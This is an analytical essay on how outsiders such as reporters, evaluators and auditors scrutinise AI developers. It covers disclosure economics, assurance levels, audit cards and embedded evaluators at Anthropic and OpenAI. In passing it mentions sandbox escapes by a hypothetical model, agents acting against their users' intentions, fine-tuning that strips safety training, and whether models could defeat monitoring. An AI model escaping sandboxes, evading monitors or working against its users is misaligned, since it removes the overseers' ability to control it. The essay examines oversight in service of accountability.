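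Questioners do better when they already know part of the answer from a document or a source. The Wall Street Journal's questions led Google to confirm break-ins it had decided not to publicise, and METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey by asking for the wording. Dye's model explains why this helps. His later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, showed that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether there is anything to disclose. If a reporter can prove that a test took place, the company can no longer imply that it has no result to disclose, even if the reporter doesn't know the score.

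The risk of a leak alone prompts less disclosure. Guttman, Kremer and a co-author at Tel Aviv University (2024) modelled a manager who must decide what to disclose before learning what the news, real or fake, will report. The manager always reveals sufficiently good information, sometimes middling information, and never the worst. Outsiders who want the worst information have to obtain it elsewhere or confront the company with what they have.

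Careful reading of public documents can also lead to questions that yield something new. Anthropic wrote in its website summary of 13 November that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack, but the full report gave a rate of several per second. A reader who compared the two could have asked which was right, and Anthropic could not have answered by repeating what it had published. It corrected the summary the next day.

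Even a good first question often needs a follow-up that identifies what the answer left out. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators about 1,200 transcripts only after they had shown how much was missing from the first few hundred. A further question about a different subject doesn't draw out the missing information. Walkinshaw could have used his written question to press Graham again about the attack, but he asked about quantum computing, and Graham repeated his earlier recommendations.

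The questions below draw on what Anthropic had already disclosed by the day of the hearing.

| What members asked | What they could have asked | Who else could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can Homeland Security see of these incidents? | Which US agency did Anthropic tell first, and on what date? | The agency |
| Are the attackers still lying in wait? | How many victims have confirmed that they shut the hackers out? | The victims |
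| Why did detection take about two weeks? | Did any system raise an alert before the one that prompted the investigation? | An investigator with access to Anthropic's logs |
| Nothing, after Graham's claim about the next model | What have attackers done that shows they are preparing for it? | Other developers, if they have seen the same activity |
| Nothing about where the victims were | Were any of the roughly 30 targets American? | The targets and the agencies that Anthropic notified |

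Anthropic would have had good reasons to withhold some details. Naming victims could harm them, and a full description of its alerts could help the next attacker. Neither reason applies strongly to a date, a count, or whether any target was American. If Graham didn't know the answers, the committee could have asked Anthropic to send them in writing by a fixed date and published them with the transcript.

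## Who controls what outsiders see and publish?

Even good questions do little for the public if the company can choose who asks them, which records they see and whether they may publish the answers. Courts and some public authorities can override a company's wishes, but evaluators and investigators usually work by invitation. They negotiate their terms in private, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that others can rarely see the contracts.

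### Six controls over a voluntary review

The table applies six possible controls to Calder, the invented company whose system card reports two sandbox escapes. In the middle column, Calder's logs record nine escapes. In the last column they record two, so a thorough review would confirm the card.

| Control | How a new fact can stay secret | How a confirmation can become a repetition |
|---|---|---|
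| Choice of reviewer | Calder picks a firm that has never studied sandbox escapes and doesn't look for them | The firm depends on Calder for income, so its agreement carries little weight |
| Scope | The review covers only the released model, but seven escapes involved an earlier version | The reviewer may assess Calder's explanation of the two escapes but not look for others |
| Data | Calder selects the logs and leaves out seven escapes | The reviewer sees only the logs of the two known escapes |
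| Time | The reviewer has a week and never reaches the other seven | The reviewer can't get through the logs and relies on Calder's count |
| Redaction | Calder removes the figure of nine as confidential | Calder removes the explanation of how the reviewer counted |
| Approval of the text | Calder refuses permission to publish, and nobody learns of the review | Calder approves only a sentence agreeing with the card |

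Approval is the most powerful of these controls because a refusal can hide the entire review. Redaction does less harm if the reviewer can tell readers that something is missing. Sato told readers that METR's evaluation of GPT-5 left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report METR had sent OpenAI, as well as details of the checklist. He thought these omissions were reasonable for a publication that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

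Control over data is harder to notice. The Hugging Face investigators could measure how much was missing from their first transcripts only because they could compare them with a copy of the message board. A reviewer who has a single set of records, chosen by the company, can't make that kind of comparison.

A company can also keep evidence out of a document from the start, leaving nothing to redact. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and publicly assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the reasons for them. Anthropic's February risk report on automated R&D contained no redactions, but it relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey. METR did not consider whether Anthropic should have published more of that evidence. Yet the survey's wording turned out to be one of the report's main weaknesses,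 and no redaction showed readers that evidence had been left out.

### Outputs, internals, documents and staff

The kind of access an outsider has also limits what a review can establish. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds:

- *Black-box access:* the tester sends inputs to the model and studies its outputs, as a customer could.
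- *Grey-box access:* the tester also sees some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word.
- *White-box access:* the tester can examine the whole model, including its weights, and train it further.
- *Outside-the-box access:* the tester gets information about how the company built and uses the model, such as documents, code, training data and internal test results. Interviews with staff can fill in what the documents leave out.

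Black-box testing gives the weakest grounds for reassurance. Nobody can try every possible input, so a tester may miss a failure that only an unusual prompt triggers. If a dangerous request is refused, the tester can't tell whether the model or a separate filter was responsible. A developer that knows the test questions can improve the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access lets a tester train the model on a few harmful examples and see whether its refusals disappear. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which this removed almost all of a model's safety training. The tester then has a better idea of what the model could do for someone who stole its weights.

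Investigators can learn things from documents and staff that no test of the model would reveal, such as whether the company trained it on the test questions, but these don't replace access to the model. The Hugging Face investigators had ample access to documents and staff, but OpenAI's terms did not let them run the main model to see whether it would behave the same way again, or search its training data for similar behaviour. METR had proposed in July that investigators of serious incidents should be able to do both for every model involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

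Companies have argued for narrower access. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which claimed while lobbying the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Google had a point about source code, since a trained model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, but that is a reason to let auditors study the weights rather than confine them to outputs.

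According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators still had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025. Even the best assessments made too little use of non-public information, and few examined how a company was run. METR's pilot with four developers in early 2026 did more of both, but only a handful of organisations have had such access.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. The auditor trusts much of what the company says at the lowest level, and assumes at the highest that the company may be trying to deceive it. The paper also gives its own rough estimates of the costs.

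| Level | What the auditor gets | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks with several versions of a model, its chain of thought and some internal information | "We found no evidence in three weeks that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack" | Secret systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
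| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, versions without safeguards, samples of logs, records of decisions and past incidents, interviews across the company | "We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release procedure" | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access to all models, with authority to examine anything | "There were no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" | Deception by people who have tampered with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
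| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | "The company kept to the agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | New methods of evasion, compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |

*The conclusions paraphrase the paper's examples.*

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as an early goal for the most advanced developers. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be practical by mid-2026. The two higher levels depend on technology that does not fully exist yet, and the paper gives 2027 as the earliest possible date for both.

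They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest level. METR had internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, which is considerably more than most evaluators get. The review is still at AAL-1 because such a short review has to accept many of the company's statements without checking them. The attestations OpenAI gave METR about GPT-5 raise the same difficulty.

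A sound audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. Staff may use an internal version with wider permissions than the public product, and the company may change a filter a week after the auditor leaves. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and findings to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change.

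One of their proposals is that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors may. If the auditor publicly records the refusal, the company loses the protection that silence gives it in the economists' models of disclosure.

The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could expect more work if companies adopted the levels. This is a reason to treat the recommended minimum with some care, though it doesn't make the distinctions less useful.

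### What an audit report should say about its own terms

Readers can judge how much an outsider's findings are worth only if the report sets out the terms. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, drew up a template from 25 earlier papers. They ask auditors to justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their evidence. They also want every report to cover:

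- who the auditors are, with their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated, and what would make the findings out of date;
- how they did it;
- what access, time, computing power and money they had;
- how the company or anyone else selected and paid them;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for full information. Some came from developers and some from outside testers. The reports averaged 1.25 for information on what the auditors evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment.

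No report got full marks for access. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute scored zero on selection and payment. The scores measure what a report disclosed, so a zero means that readers had no way to rule out a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence of one.

In an example of the best recent practice, Wijk and colleagues disclosed who had set the scope of the Hugging Face investigation, what OpenAI could remove, and what they themselves had accepted from the company. Outsiders can criticise these terms only because the team disclosed them.

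### Are developers right to hold back?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's case for limits. The forum, an association of leading developers, recommends that assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary" and that companies protect their training data and model weights. It points out that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that repeating a company's tests takes time and computing power.

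The security argument is strongest for model weights and for flaws that the company has not yet fixed, because a leak could cause the harm an audit is supposed to prevent. But Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run whatever analysis they like on the weights without the weights leaving the company's control. The risk of theft is therefore a better reason to supervise access than to refuse it.

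Trade secrets are more difficult because the same fact can matter to a competitor and a safety researcher. OpenAI's intellectual property redactions in the Hugging Face report included a figure for the length of the transcripts and part of the name of the agent that organised much of the work. Neither detail seems important to the findings, and the investigators marked both redactions, but readers cannot check whether a competitor could have used the missing information.

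The financial cost is modest for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing, but staff time is scarcer, especially during an emergency. OpenAI at first decided against collecting more data for the Hugging Face investigators because of the time it would take. It then produced a fuller set within two weeks, so the work was less of a burden than it had first appeared.

A deeper flaw in the forum's "minimum information" rule is that nobody can know the minimum in advance. METR learned that Anthropic's survey question was badly worded only by reading the question itself. A company that believed its survey was sound could honestly have thought a summary was enough. The forum itself reports that repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle but important problems, including errors in how the developer ran them. This is a reason to let assessors see more than the developer thinks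 they need.

### Keeping the company's goodwill

Outsiders who work by invitation have their own reasons to be careful. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they did not want to deter companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected judgement calls they made in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report, although they stand by its conclusions.

The reasoning is sound as long as companies are free to refuse. OpenAI did not have to share any transcripts, and a report that its staff considered unfair could have persuaded other developers to investigate their next incident alone. But readers can't tell which judgement calls the concern affected, or whether a blunter version would have left a different impression. Standing by the conclusions doesn't answer either question, because emphasis and tone also affect what people take from a report.

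Some critics would remove the dilemma by making investigations compulsory, as they are after air accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash whether or not the manufacturer agrees. It can subpoena evidence, and it writes and publishes its own conclusions. The manufacturer's engineers help establish the facts but do not write the analysis.

Aviation law also addresses some of the developers' objections. The board may not release cockpit voice recordings, but it publishes the relevant parts of the transcript. It can disclose a trade secret when public safety requires it, usually after hearing from the company. Lawyers can't use its report as evidence in a claim for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. An AI investigator could treat a model's chain of thought like a cockpit recording, publishing the passages that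 explain an incident and keeping the rest private.

The comparison is also weaker because everyone knows when an airliner has crashed, whereas Google's three break-ins stayed out of the news for months. Compulsory investigation would do little without a duty to report incidents and keep the logs. It would also need a threshold for which incidents to investigate, because The Decoder reports that METR's pilot alone documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, and METR expects a full investigation of one serious incident to take weeks or months.

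Governments may struggle to hire the necessary experts, and a company under legal orders might hand over only what the order lists. Compulsion also doesn't guarantee independence. Brundage and colleagues cite the 737 MAX, for which Boeing did much of the certification itself even though the system was compulsory.

The case for compelling companies to cooperate is strongest after an incident that harms someone outside the company. OpenAI set the scope of the July investigation even though Hugging Face was the victim. For routine testing, outsiders may get more through goodwill than through a subpoena, provided they publish the terms. METR does not call for compulsion in its own proposal. It asks companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead the most serious investigations or review them in depth.

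### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff. The main argument for them, set out in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that testing the final version of a model comes too late. Apollo had an interest in the idea because it was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. But the Hugging Face attack supports its argument. Most of the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no pre-release test would have covered it.

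Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in private negotiations on 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work, which could make it harder for staff to speak frankly.

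Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. But it said it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms, which confirms part of the story. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen an existing contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent.

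On 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms for METR, writing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six-member team has company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

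Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). OpenAI had much more control under its terms for the Hugging Face investigation, which let it remove almost any non-public information.

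These rights belong to evaluators in the top tier of three. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. In October, METR was the only organisation in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

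Restricting new evaluators at first is understandable, since Anthropic has to trust them with sensitive material. But it also lets Anthropic block a new firm's first critical report. A reader who sees a favourable review from an evaluator in the lowest tier can't know whether an unfavourable one exists.

METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture, or design, of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other developers. The company says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

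The architecture matters to safety because METR's earlier conclusion that models would struggle to defeat Anthropic's monitoring depended partly on the models having to write down long chains of reasoning. If Anthropic changed that part of the design, the evaluators would need to know, and the company would decide whether to tell them. The arrangement therefore doesn't meet the paper's definition of AAL-3, in which the auditor can examine anything, and is closer to AAL-2.

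Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, also objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Krell has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but the Hugging Face investigation partly supports his argument, since three people there had to leave most of the reading to AI.

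Payment is another weak point. METR does not take money from companies for this kind of assessment, but Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors have repeatedly been lenient with clients who chose and paid them, with Enron and Wirecard as the best-known cases. They also want auditors to keep assessment strictly separate from consulting, which is Accenture's main business.

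### How much had changed by December?

Most of what the companies had promised was still at an early stage. METR's team had started work at Anthropic by mid-October, and METR published its reviews of the August risk report soon afterwards. METR has promised to describe the team's access and its limits in its report on the embedded work. In September, Anthropic was still working out what Accenture's AI business, Faculty, could see and how it would report. A month later, Anthropic still described its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage. Talks with Hugging Face had only begun.

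The clearest result at OpenAI was METR and Redwood Research's test of the company's monitoring, but the project lasted only three weeks, and OpenAI had pledged continuing access.

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. According to Anthropic's summary, they pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company could hire a friendly firm, give it a narrow task, keep the right to approve its report, and still claim to have an outside evaluator.

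California's governor has signed the bill for a registry of AI auditors, and Illinois has enacted an audit law. A registry helps people find out who the auditors are, but it does not give auditors access to logs. Brundage and colleagues want a body that also sets standards, inspects auditors' work and can withdraw their credentials. California's November recommendations would require independent testing, but they are not yet law.

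A law requiring audits would stop developers from refusing them, but it would leave developers' other controls in place unless it addressed those too. If the developer still chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and kept the full report private, the public might learn little more than that an audit had taken place. The European Commission's power to demand information is similarly limited because the answers can stay confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to boards, and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor has certified as fair. An arbitrator, rather than the company, would settle disputes over redactions.
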